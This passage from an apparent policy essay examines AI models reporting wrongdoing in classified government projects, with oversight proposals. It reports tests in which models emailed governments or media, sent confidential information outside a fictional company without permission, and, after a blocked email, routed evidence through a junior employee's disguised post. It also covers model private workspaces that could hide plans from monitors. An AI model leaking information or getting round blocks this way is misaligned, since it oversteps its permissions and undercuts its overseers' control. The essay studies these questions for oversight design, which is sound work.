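*Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model contacted the government in 77.8 percent of runs when the instructions encouraged bold action and it could send email. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports Browne's July 2025 results for Grok 4, which contacted the government in every run and the media in 80 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the least likely to report.

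The setup seems to explain much of this behavior. *What can be learned from scary demos?* describes a similar test of two Claude models. The original instructions told the model that nobody would monitor its outputs and that it could decide when to use its tools. Reporting largely disappeared when the experimenter removed both statements and combined the model's two tools into one. The experimenter stopped each run after at most four turns, which may have missed up to half of the reports, but the pattern was clear.

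More recent models rarely reported to outsiders in a test by Lynch and colleagues, which placed an agent in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety claim. The agent found evidence against the claim, but the company's leaders told it to drop the matter. The agent sent confidential information outside the company without permission in only nine of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did.

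In an earlier version of this test, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee and helped her write an innocent-looking question for researchers at other companies, which she posted. In a classified project, an employee who followed such advice might commit a crime, and the model would serve her much better by sending her to an inspector general.

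A single model can also behave differently from one run to the next. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which a model had to improve a company's investor pitch and came across a file showing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. Sometimes the model added a warning to the pitch, sometimes it refused to continue, and sometimes it improved the pitch without comment.

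None of these experiments gives a reliable false-alarm rate, because the scenarios contained real evidence of wrongdoing. A useful test would also include innocent events that look suspicious, such as an engineer deleting a safety test because a better one has replaced it. Even a low false-alarm rate could overwhelm investigators. If a project ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and one in 1,000 produced a mistaken report, an inspector general would receive 100 a day. The ICIG's whole hotline received six or seven contacts a day in the six months to March 2026.

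Leading developers currently want their models to refuse and not to report on their own initiative. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's rules, which forbid a model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue before it considers anything more drastic. This is a sensible default while models misjudge situations so often, but it means the person who gave the order may be the only one who knows the model refused.

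AI may also refuse less often than people do. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which people asked AI agents for profitable misconduct more often than they asked human agents, and the AI agents complied more often. The researchers used a game in which people could profit from false reports of dice rolls at a charity's expense, and concluded that outside observers could limit the damage by blowing the whistle.

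### Why a model's report has no legal standing

The urgent concern procedure is open to an "employee of an element of the intelligence community" or a contractor, as quoted by the Office of Legal Counsel in 2019. An AI model is neither, so if it sent a report to the ICIG, the 14-day period would not start and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) would have no duty to forward anything to Congress. The model also could not use the employee's right to approach the intelligence committees.

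The bans on reprisal also protect only people. If a model reported an abuse, an official could retrain or delete it without violating those bans, though destroying evidence can be a crime under other laws.

A model's report could still be useful, but only if it reached someone independent of the accused official. An employee who received it could file a complaint based on it, because the law does not require first-hand knowledge. The employee would then have whatever protection their job carries, and the normal deadlines would apply. An inspector general could also treat the report as a lead and open an investigation.

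### Keeping people, records and refusals in the system

Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even once AI can do all of the work, and that several people review the code. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes that a government project have a board to limit AI systems' authority, and that human oversight increase as AI speeds up the research.

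Such posts would preserve witnesses only if the people in them could understand the work. Someone who approves thousands of changes a day would add to *n* in the formula but have almost no chance of noticing an abuse. The reviewers would need good tools, time to investigate and the power to stop the work. They should also report to different managers, so that one leader could not choose or frighten them all. Since 2022 the law has clearly protected employees who report problems as part of their normal duties, which would help these reviewers.

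Human review would slow the project down. Forethought acknowledges that burdensome safeguards are easier for leaders to remove, especially in a crisis. Congress could make removal harder by writing the reviewers' posts into law.

Inspectors general also need direct access to logs. The ICIG already has a legal right to records but often depends on the agency under investigation to provide them. Sending the ICIG a full copy of every log would solve that problem, but spies could steal the copy and the project secrets in it. It would be safer to keep the full logs inside the project and send the ICIG only their cryptographic hashes. Investigators could then read the logs on site and use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them, unless the DNI stopped the investigation.

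Forethought's third suggestion is to train models to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. This should work best in clear cases, such as an order to falsify evidence, and is harder when officials disagree about what the law allows. A government model might learn to treat an order as lawful because the President's lawyers had approved it. An official could also switch to a more obedient model, much as officials have replaced reluctant subordinates. The choice of model could matter a great deal, given how differently DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved in the record-tampering test.

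A refusal would be more valuable if someone outside the project heard about it. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes an approved channel for models to report a wider range of misconduct. Such reports would not be leaks, so developers could permit them without letting models contact whomever they like. But models might need private workspaces to keep suspects from finding out about a report, and a badly behaved model could use one to hide its own plans. The essay therefore recommends that monitors be able to read everything in these workspaces.

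A classified project could begin with a short list of serious acts that people can check, such as disabling logs or adding a hidden instruction. When a model refused to do one of them, the system would automatically notify cleared staff in an inspector general's office, who could examine the evidence before accusing anyone. According to the essay, companies are likely to have little incentive to adopt AI whistleblowing voluntarily, and regulation may be necessary. The leaders of a secret government project would have even less reason to adopt it, so Congress would probably have to require it before the project replaced most of its staff.
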